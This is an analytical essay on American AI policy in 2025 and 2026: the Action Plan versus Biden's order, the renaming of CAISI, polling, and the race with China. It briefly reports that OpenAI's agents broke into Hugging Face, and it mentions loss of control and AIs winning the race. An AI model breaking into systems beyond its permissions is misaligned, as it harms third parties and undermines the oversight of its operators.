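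Cooperation with China is a bigger problem. A treaty on dangerous AI would require each side to let the other check what it was building, which security officials want to hide. Describing AI risk in terms of national strength may also have changed what people worried about AI wanted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration became concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. They came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with rivalry with China, this belief led to a strategy of stopping China from building it first. If that history is right, taking AI risk seriously helped produce the race that safety advocates now want to slow down.

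Still, rivals can sometimes cooperate because they fear each other. In May 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported plans for the United States and China to establish some sort of AI safety protocol, and the argument that this was possible only because the United States held the lead. That argument justified cooperation in terms of national strength, which may have been the only terms the administration would accept. But by the Commerce Department's analysis, a leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind, and an agreement that depends on an American lead gives China a reason to wait until it has caught up.

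The usual defense of the new language is that an argument protects no one if nobody in power will listen to it. The mood in Congress in 2025 gave this defense some support. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern about AI on Capitol Hill, whereas the debate two years earlier had included sweeping calls for regulation. A lobbyist who asked that Congress for a global pause would have failed, but one who asked for better protection of model weights had a chance, and that protection is useful whichever disaster one fears.

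That is good advice for a meeting with a senator, but it applies less well to columnists, who can also try to change what senators are willing to hear. Opinion about AI was moving quickly, as Wildeford had pointed out, so an argument that failed in 2025 might succeed a year later if people kept making it.

### How audiences respond

Research on press coverage of AI risk has mostly examined which risks appear. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyzes news from richer and poorer countries, and notes that earlier research on how an outlet's politics affects its framing of AI had produced mixed results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) calculates the share of each country's articles that reported on each category in MIT's list of AI risks. Coverage differed significantly between countries in every category except privacy and security. Counts like these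 don't show whether an article presents cyberattacks as a threat to humanity or to American power.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) comes closer to addressing framing by combining large-scale text analysis with interviews. It cites an earlier study of AI news that proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the movement for developing AI as fast as possible), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. Rosenblatt doesn't fit neatly into any of them because he uses the risk of losing control of AI to argue for a race.

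No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people's reactions to extinction, security and competitiveness versions of the same proposal. The nearest is a preregistered online experiment on environmental messages, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Messages about AI's environmental benefits made people more optimistic about its effects and less supportive of regulating it, so framing can shift opinion on AI rules. An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* in 2019, tested messages about an arms race with China. Most had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of such a race reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%.

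Polls offer weaker but more recent evidence, and they suggest that voters never needed AI risk restated as a matter of national strength to take it seriously. A July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters used the exact wording of that year's extinction statement, and 70% agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result. The firm had found much the same in March 2025 among 2,299 registered voters. Jones (2026) reported for Semafor, in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, that a survey for a coalition of creative organizations found more support for AI guardrails than for the belief that America must lead China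 in technology.

Americans value US leadership in AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that their view broadly matches the White House's talk of a race for dominance. But RAND asked people to rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10 without having them weigh it against other goals.

The most useful comparison is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. When voters had to choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI opportunity, much the same contrast Vance drew at the start of his speech, they chose safety review by 69% to 19%. Mandatory "safety testing" before release got 71% support, while government testing for national security got 59%, the lowest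 of the eight.

Brundage had expected security to unite the parties, but in this survey safety did so better. Safety testing was supported by 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans, while national-security testing was supported by 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. The seven-point gap among Republicans is small for a group of about 339 people. The questions also differed in more than the reason for testing, and some voters may have liked the test but disliked the idea of the government running it.

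## Did the policy drop safety or only the word?

Columnists mostly judged the 2025 change by what politicians said, but comparing Biden's order with the Action Plan gives a firmer answer. Trump ended the main legal duty the order had placed on AI developers. But his administration kept the government's testing body under a new name, and its plan included more safety research than many safety advocates had expected. People who read the plan closely disagreed mostly about how much its proposals were worth, which the documents can't show.

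### The reporting duty

Biden's reporting rules covered more than the size of a training run. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer had to report what its own red-team tests had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself. Anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable. Officials would therefore have known who could train such a model as well as who was training one.

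In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the underlying order four months later, and the Action Plan contains no replacement. The plan says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is more careful than Rosen's description of the order as "overly onerous", because it puts the burden in the future.

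If a company's tests showed that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Biden's order required the company to tell the government, but after the revocation no federal AI rule required it to tell anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to their major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the testing transparent to the public.

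Most of the order's other safety provisions were instructions to agencies. For example, NIST had to write guidelines for red-team tests, and the Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the agencies had essentially finished this work and described three things Trump might do with the results. One was to keep whatever supported American leadership and cut the reporting requirements, which is roughly what happened.

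### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute after Biden's order, but the order did not establish it, so revoking the order did not abolish the institute. Trump's January order left its future open. In February 2025 its supporters feared that the administration would cut it severely or close it. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an online civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Mark MacCarthy, who had welcomed the end of "AI safety", urged Congress in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) to make the institute permanent for the sake of national security and American leadership.

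Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts and that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The planned name still included the word "safety", but five days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

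Lutnick's reason, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint is puzzling when applied to the institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers and could not regulate anyone. It fits Biden's reporting duty better. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, had pointed out that Biden used a Cold War defense law to impose that duty, in an order that also addressed "algorithmic discrimination" and lost jobs. But Trump had revoked the order four months before Lutnick spoke.

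The new center's job was closer to the old one than Lutnick's words suggest. In the same announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers to national security. It also told CAISI to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of human control. The phrase "such as" leaves room for it, but "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that nobody has yet seen. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise described a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluations continuing.

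Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, made the fullest case that the word mattered. They recalled that the institute's founders started from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". In their view, "security" covers measurable dangers, while "safety" implies a commitment to reduce harm generally, including long-term and catastrophic harm. They saw in the renaming the influence of companies such as OpenAI, which had suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the government. They had also analyzed the 10,068 public comments on the forthcoming Action Plan. About 94% of the civil society responses focused on the public interest and responsible AI, while 41% of those from large technology companies favored faster development.

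The comments show that the administration had heard other views, but they don't show that the new name changed the center's work. Later events at NIST suggest that officials could drop the word "safety" and keep the testing. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organizations, citing the Action Plan, and restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group was to look for solutions to misinformation, a term the plan called for deleting from NIST's risk framework.

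### The Action Plan's safety provisions

Several parts of the plan bear on catastrophic risk. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, would lead a research program on *interpretability* (trying to explain why a model produced a particular output), *control* (finding ways to keep a system within limits that people set), and *robustness* (making models harder to trick with malicious inputs). The plan also supports *evaluations*, or tests of what models can do and how reliably they do it. CAISI would use some of these to assess national-security risks, above all cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The *biosecurity* measures are mainly meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. The *incident response* measures would prepare for AI failures that could disrupt essential services.

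| Measure | Under Biden | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Duty on developers | No replacement |
| Government tests of frontier models | Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute | Recommendation: tests by CAISI in partnership with developers |
| Guidelines for testing | Instruction to agencies, with deadlines | Recommendation, without deadlines |
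| Interpretability, control and robustness research | No dedicated program in the order's safety section | Recommendation: DARPA program, no stated budget |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Condition of federal research funding | Recommendation: similar condition, with enforcement |
| AI incidents | Instruction to assess risks to infrastructure every year | Recommendation: add AI to emergency response plans |

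The plan's rules on DNA screening are stricter than those in Biden's order. Screening means that a company selling custom DNA checks that a customer is legitimate and isn't asking for part of a pathogen. Biden told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed a screening framework, and suggested that suppliers could simply attest that they did. Trump's officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Neither requirement would apply to a laboratory that takes no federal money.

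The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood", which makes the models' behavior hard to predict. A safety advocate could have written the same thing, but the plan calls for better research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Similarly, it calls for CAISI to test American models partly because these probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have.

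All of these measures appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Several headings begin with "Invest", but the plan itself provides no money. It also proposes almost no safety requirements for AI developers. The clearest new condition on frontier developers applies only to those selling models to the government, who would have to keep their systems free of "top-down ideological bias".

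### The safety advocates' reviews

Zvi Mowshowitz called the Paris meeting an "anti-safety summit". Five months later he reviewed the Action Plan heading by heading in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He had feared that the plan would do more harm than good, but he found proposals "far superior to the rhetoric" and congratulated Dean Ball, one of its main authors.

He was surprised to find a section on interpretability and control. He was glad that CAISI would test frontier models, and he praised the biosecurity measures because he considered biological weapons the biggest near-term practical danger. The administration had just agreed to the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, so he had not expected it to propose stricter enforcement of export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips are. He also liked a proposal, which few columnists mentioned, for the Defense Department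 to arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

His usual complaint was that the measures lacked "sufficient teeth". He asked how the government would make sure it tested models before release and what it would do if it found something. He thought the biosecurity measures were helpful but nowhere near enough. "Secure is the new code word," he wrote of the section on secure AI, which dealt mainly with attackers feeding a system malicious inputs. That focus leaves out a system that pursues the wrong goal without any attacker, which is a problem for Brundage's hope that security could become "the new safety".

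Mowshowitz also worried about the threat to the funding of states with "burdensome" AI rules. He wouldn't have minded if the administration targeted only state laws on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centers, but he feared it would target measures such as New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Trump had called for a single federal standard at the plan's launch, which made a broader reading of "burdensome" more likely.

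The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or loss of human control. Mowshowitz believed the people who wrote it were preparing for AGI as well as they could without admitting it. He was guessing at their motives, but Ball's 2026 essay with Ben Buchanan about AI's "profound dangers" makes the guess more plausible.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement, judged the plan much as Mowshowitz did. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #60* found "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" and listed eight relevant sections, including those on chip controls and cybersecurity. It called them a great step in the right direction and better than the administration's earlier talk had led people to expect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* also counted interpretability and safety standards among the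 plan's main features, alongside infrastructure and export controls.

The Center for AI Safety warned in its newsletter that the export program could put dangerous AI in the hands of malicious actors unless the buyers had good security. Under the program, American companies would sell chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance, whereas the Biden administration had tried to limit the spread of dangerous AI abroad. The Center was less worried about the plan's support for openly available models, because the specific measures mostly gave computing power to academic researchers, who rarely build frontier models.

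### What the critics had noticed

Critics who called the plan deregulation or a gift to industry may have known about these sections. Parmy Olson and Nicholas Garcia both mentioned the plan's promises on safety. Congressional Democrats, whose response Mowshowitz quoted at length, were alarmed by "the absence of regulatory structure". Recommendations for more research do not address that objection, and they would not have satisfied Public Citizen either.

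Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the best evidence for doubting that the promises would achieve much. HAI's analysts counted 103 recommended actions. Around a third had no lead agency, none had a timetable, and it was unclear whether there would be new money. The plan was a roadmap without the force of law, and the analysts thought its research on interpretability and robustness faced "an uncertain future" without more detail. But they saw continuity with Biden in the government's work on evaluating models, and didn't regard the plan as simple deregulation. They also thought a proposed center for sharing information about AI security threats could lead to a system for reporting AI failures. The main thing they found missing was a clear commitment to protect the public from fraud, discrimination, invasions of privacy and the sexual exploitation of children.

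Some of the Brookings contributors doubted that the agencies could do the work. Stephanie Pell pointed out that the plan depended on recruiting leading AI researchers into a government that had just purged federal workers and demoralized many who stayed. Raj Korpan made a similar point about the National Science Foundation, which was supposed to help make AI more trustworthy even though the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of its grants. The government needs money and staff to deliver the research it promises, whereas a duty on companies at least produces reports if they obey it.

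Ivan Lopez, using health care as his example, welcomed the proposed evaluations but said they would help only if hospitals acted on the results. The plan also encouraged a "try-first" culture of adopting AI quickly, while one review had found that only 5% of studies of language models in medicine used real patient data. Lopez wanted hospitals to test a system on their own patients, because a model that does well on shared data can fail elsewhere. The same difficulty applies to catastrophic risk, since a laboratory test may not reveal how a model behaves once millions of people use it.

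After the Paris summit, Peter Wildeford asked for tests, thresholds and response plans. The Action Plan proposed tests and response plans but set no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release, so Mowshowitz's question about what the government would do with a bad test result remains open.

### The speech and the plan

The plan was more consistent with Vance's Paris speech than the reactions to the two suggest. Like the speech, it dealt mostly with threats from hostile people, such as terrorists who want a pathogen, hackers, and foreign companies that might hide backdoors in their models. Research on control is the main exception. Pell wrote that the plan's deregulation and emphasis on dominance "should be no surprise" after Paris.

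The speech and the plan give readers different evidence about policy. Vance told foreign leaders what should come first but gave no agency a task, so his audience had to guess from his tone what the government would do. The plan specifies which agencies should do what, and a program to study how models work can be useful regardless of Vance's view of "hand-wringing" about safety.

The plan won praise from Anthropic and even from Beff Jezos, the online persona of a prominent advocate of the fastest possible AI development. Mowshowitz thought people who worry about AI care mostly about actions, while many who don't worry care mostly about "vibes", so a defiant document full of sensible measures could please both groups. That explanation flatters his own side, though he too had paid plenty of attention to Vance's tone in February.

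He was more convincing when he said that safety advocates had "severely lowered expectations". People who had expected the administration to destroy the testing program could reasonably be pleased by a list of unfunded recommendations. The same list looks worse compared with Biden's order, because it replaced none of the information that companies had been legally required to provide.

He also argued that safety and speed did not yet conflict much, because "You can't deploy what you can't rely upon." A company that wants to sell AI to a hospital or an army needs it to work predictably, so even someone who cares only about winning should pay for more research on reliability. He accepted that safety and speed would conflict at some point. The plan did not specify which should then take priority, although its opening declaration that America must win the race suggests that speed would.

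The opening's claim that winning "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing" annoyed him because "will" left no room for anything to go wrong. He thought the AIs themselves were the most likely winners of the race.

He thought the race language did the most harm in the section on international bodies, which directed American diplomats to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence but did not mention safety. He could understand a country compromising on safety at home if it believed it was in a race. But international standards apply to its rivals too, and he thought their whole purpose was to prevent a race to the bottom.

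In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety objected to the claim in America's AI Action Plan that AI's promise "is ours to seize, or to lose". It pointed out that electricity and the internet benefited people far beyond the countries that led their development, so Americans could gain from AI without dominating it. The Center concluded that Washington's real concern was the balance of power with China. The comparison with electricity and the internet is weaker on that point, because sharing in a technology's benefits does little to protect a country from a rival that uses it to gain a military advantage. The Center acknowledged reasons to worry about Chinese dominance, but it wanted the United States to manage the race as well as accelerate it.

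## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China?

People who would choose speed over safety usually give China as the reason, and Trump did so himself on 13 September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* that Trump counted the end of humanity among the "things that won't happen" and estimated the American lead over China at roughly a year. Bolt (2026) quotes his statement "Whoever Wins AI, Wins" in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*.

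The argument that safety rules would cost the United States its lead has four premises: the United States and China are racing to build the best AI, the winner will gain lasting power, safety rules slow American companies down, and China will not slow down in return. A writer who rejects any one of these has little reason to fear that the rules will give China that power. To oppose the rules, a writer who accepts all four must also think that losing the lead would be worse than whatever the rules might prevent, a comparison Trump avoided by denying the danger.

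In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) named this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight because this will help it dominate AI. The belief was popular in Silicon Valley before Trump returned to office. As Transformer recounts, Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

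### The race and its prize

Most columnists, including several who wanted rules, accepted that there was a race. Derek Hunter wrote in the conservative outlet Townhall (2025) that Biden had let China overtake the United States in hypersonic weapons and shipbuilding, and that the same must not happen with AI. Robert Maginnis feared that America would lose its "strategic freedom" if it were defeated, but he denied in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* that winning meant "turning AI loose with no rules".

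The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, rejected the idea of a race between the two countries, arguing that companies compete for customers while the countries share one digital economy. Semiconductors are the third most traded good in the world, their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China, and users choose freely between American and Chinese models. This argument describes the market for chatbots and coding tools well. It applies less well to a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's software, since a government could use it against a trading partner.

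The argument that winning the AI race would bring a lasting advantage relies heavily on history. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* explains the usual analogy with Britain, whose industrial revolution made it rich and spread its laws, language and institutions. On this view, the first country to make a decisive breakthrough in AI might reach "civilizational escape velocity" and never be caught.

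Britain is a mixed precedent, because Germany and the United States caught up with it. A lead in AI would last longer only if something helped the leader pull further ahead, most likely AI that does AI research. A laboratory with slightly better artificial researchers could then build much better ones before its rivals did, so a gap of a few months might matter enormously. But developers would also have very little time to notice that a system was escaping their control. A columnist who expects this therefore has the strongest reasons both to care about the race and to want testing.

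*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania policy institute Perry World House, questions whether the race has a visible endpoint. It recommends keeping what local advantages one can while working on the dangers both countries face. It notes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI but has not described the race as a war to win or lose. Leading Chinese developers also think less about AGI than American ones do.

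### How large the lead is

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander divided the race into computing power, models and applications. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years in models.

The gap between models now looks smaller than that. The Commerce Department estimates it at about eight months, and Trump at about a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the Internet Governance Project called the world's largest open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI warned officials privately that Chinese companies were catching up through illicit "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A Brookings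 comparison of the two countries' strategies also describes distillation as a serious problem but finds that it doesn't fully explain China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and American researchers recognize genuine innovations in the Chinese laboratories' published work.

China is probably already ahead in putting AI to use, according to an April 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had passed 100 million daily users, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Download and robot counts are rough measures of how much AI helps an economy, but testing the most advanced American model would hardly affect them.

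### What safety rules would cost

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until spring 2026, made the case against rules most often. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race. In August he attacked the idea of a federal agency for testing AI as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. These are very different kinds of regulation, and a columnist in Townhall (2026) distinguished between them where Sacks did not. The columnist thought regulating AI "into paralysis" would be a disaster, but scrutinizing the few frontier systems that could threaten national security was "common sense".

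Alexander estimated what safety rules would cost. The main bills he considered, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to run the tests itself and guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would be about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%. He added another 1% for the measures that safety advocates were likely to request next. At a total of 2%, a tenfold US advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8 times.

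If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as he assumed, a 2% increase in costs would shorten the American lead by roughly three to six days. His figures are guesses, and a company could face much larger costs if a test forced it to retrain a model. But his figures would have to be off by a factor of ten or more for the rules to shorten the lead by even a month or two.

A rule that makes companies wait does more to shorten the US lead. Under the thirty-day reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026, a company could lose a month, which is an eighth of an eight-month lead. But the company can use its new model internally during that month and begin training the next one. The delay mainly affects customers, so it matters more to someone concerned with sales than to someone concerned with how soon companies reach superintelligence.

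Alexander took the risk from laws about everyday uses of AI more seriously. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they used for decisions might discriminate. A trillion-dollar company can handle that paperwork, but a small clinic may decide not to use AI at all. That could hurt the United States, because China hopes to win by using AI widely. So Sacks had a better argument against a patchwork of state laws than against federal tests of frontier models.

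Jon Decker, who runs the conservative group American Commitment, had more recent evidence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone until the department lifted the ban on 30 June. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers vetted by the government. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), Decker blamed Anthropic for these restrictions. He thought the company could hardly complain that officials believed its years of warnings about catastrophe. He feared that only "government-anointed insiders" would get the best models.

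These restrictions are probably the best evidence that government action on AI risk can hurt American companies. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the private intelligence firm Stratfor, concluded that the restrictions threatened to slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. But Decker himself called the decision against Anthropic's models "inexplicable", even though he had just explained it. Critics cited by the Internet Governance Project complained more specifically that the government reviewed models without written standards or any way to appeal.

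Unpredictable policy is harmful in itself. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that Senate Democrats argued in August that unclear policy was pushing American firms toward cheap Chinese models. The title of an op-ed by Georgetown's Sam Bresnick, *How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands* (CSET, 2026), suggests much the same. A published rule with fixed deadlines would avoid most of these problems, so Decker's examples are stronger evidence against improvised controls than against rules in general.

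Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought Sacks was offering a false choice between safety and progress. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people are glad the state licenses drivers. These examples are a good answer to the fear that regulation would leave only one or two AI companies, but they are less useful on China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with Chinese ones. His better example was the Cold War, which the United States won while strictly regulating nuclear material.

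The same edition of Kahn's newsletter reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Nobody knows whether earlier rules would have prevented the accident, but it delayed parts of OpenAI's work for longer than Alexander estimated the rules would.

Two other Washington Examiner writers opposed restraint for reasons that did not depend on any such estimate. One of them, Tiana Lowe Doescher, wrote in September, after the heads of the leading laboratories had called for a slowdown. The title of her column, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), indicates that she feared weak AI more than powerful AI. If she is right, a slowdown would be a mistake even without competition from China. Her view depends on how much good powerful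 AI would do and how likely people are to keep control of it.

Peter Laffin was gloomier in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* (2026). He argued that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans have lost, so the realistic course is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small." But Americans don't need a common moral philosophy to agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, though they may well be too divided to agree on what it should teach children about sex or religion. Voters in both parties supported mandatory safety testing equally in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

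### Whether China would slow down

Sacks told his critics that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replied that China already had stricter laws than the United States on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content. Ezra Klein had made a similar point in 2023, when China published draft rules for generative AI. He found the rules "much more restrictive" than anything under discussion in the West, and so doubted there was a race at all, as quoted in NonZero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*.

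China does regulate AI, but its rules are weak evidence that it would accept limits on dangerous models. Beijing mainly wants to control what its citizens read and to preserve social order, and a company that labels every picture its model makes can still train a more powerful model. The rules are more useful as evidence about how regulation affects competitiveness. Chinese companies have closed much of the gap with American ones since 2023 under regulations that Klein considered severe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any substantial regulation makes a country fall behind.

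Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called the claim that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. By September 2026, some of the public evidence supported him. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, a column for Semafor, Gold (2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development accelerate without ground rules. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold observed that even Xi took a different position. This weakens the view that China rejects all restraint. But Xi loses little by recommending restraint while China is behind, so his words would be stronger evidence if a Chinese company gave something up.

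Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, argued that the US and Chinese governments would have to cooperate. In March 2025, after a visit to China, he compared working together on AI with the nuclear arms control that helped keep the world stable from the 1970s. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025), written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes his warning that without common standards of trust for AGI, the two countries "will not be able to do anything together." Later that year, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman predicted that AI would force them to compete fiercely for dominance while cooperating more deeply than ever.

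Arms control is an encouraging precedent because the Americans and Soviets negotiated while each was still trying to get ahead. But their agreements were easier to check than an AI agreement would be, because satellites could count missile silos. A government can hide a training run inside an ordinary data center and copy the resulting model onto a few disks. Friedman explained why both countries needed an agreement more convincingly than he explained how either would know that the other was keeping it.

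In his May 2026 New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, he asked for something narrower. He relied on Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that the two countries must control the spread of AI agents that can break into software, because their companies had built these agents first. Two months later, Moonshot published Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Once a company has released a model this way, nobody can recall it, so an agreement on distribution would require China to give up one of its main ways of competing.

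Other writers also thought cooperation could be in both countries' interest. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in an op-ed for Fortune (2026), described the situation as a stag hunt, as Mowshowitz had. They thought cooperation would be useful partly for avoiding mistakes, such as a military escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other. The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) took up an argument from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees one arms race among companies and another between the two countries. Ferguson accepts much of the race argument but draws the opposite conclusion from Trump's. Because Washington declines to regulate the companies largely on account of China, he thinks controlling them requires an agreement with Beijing.

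The Internet Governance Project thought that many of those asking for such cooperation were contradicting themselves. It said American companies and officials warned that AI might escape human control, which would be a reason for countries to slow down together, but also described AI as a race against an enemy, which would be a reason for each country to speed up alone. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The project's essay says that Anthropic signed too, although it also wants to deny China advanced chips.

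Companies can warn that AI is dangerous to justify rules and make their products sound powerful, and warn about China to resist rules they dislike. But someone can consistently believe both that AI is dangerous and that China would exploit an American pause. That person should oppose a pause by the United States alone and support one that binds both countries, which is roughly what the letter proposed. The harder problem is that chip controls give China a reason to distrust an American offer of such a deal.

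### Other ways to lose the lead

If America's lead over China is too important to risk on safety tests, it is hard to see why America should sell China advanced chips. Parmy Olson noticed this contradiction when the administration let Nvidia resume its H20 sales in July 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reported that the sales had angered Washington's national-security experts, who otherwise shared the administration's aims. Some of Trump's allies on the right also objected to chip sales. According to an opinion piece in The Fulcrum, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, "railed against the decision" to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

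Alexander quantified the contradiction using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, or ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed the sale of the advanced chips under discussion in 2025, the United States would add only about twice as much as China. By Alexander's conversion of computing power into time, that is a lead of only four to seven months. Selling the chips would therefore eliminate most of America's lead, while the safety rules would shorten it by a few days. Yet Sacks opposed the rules and, as Platformer noted, vocally supported loosening the chip controls.

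Jensen Huang and Hunter, in his Townhall column, defended the sales by arguing that China would otherwise buy from someone else. Hunter added that a seller can keep the best chips at home. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted Huang calling the controls "a failure" that only encouraged China to build its own industry. Alexander thought China would build that industry anyway, because it had wanted for decades to be self-sufficient. He also asked whether people who believe that restrictions make China stronger would welcome much stricter safety rules for America, since by the same reasoning these should make American companies stronger too.

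Sacks had adopted Huang's other argument, that sales make foreign customers depend on American technology. That position is consistent, but it is about a contest for market share. It does not support the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will rule everyone else, and someone who believed that claim would not want to help a rival train its models.

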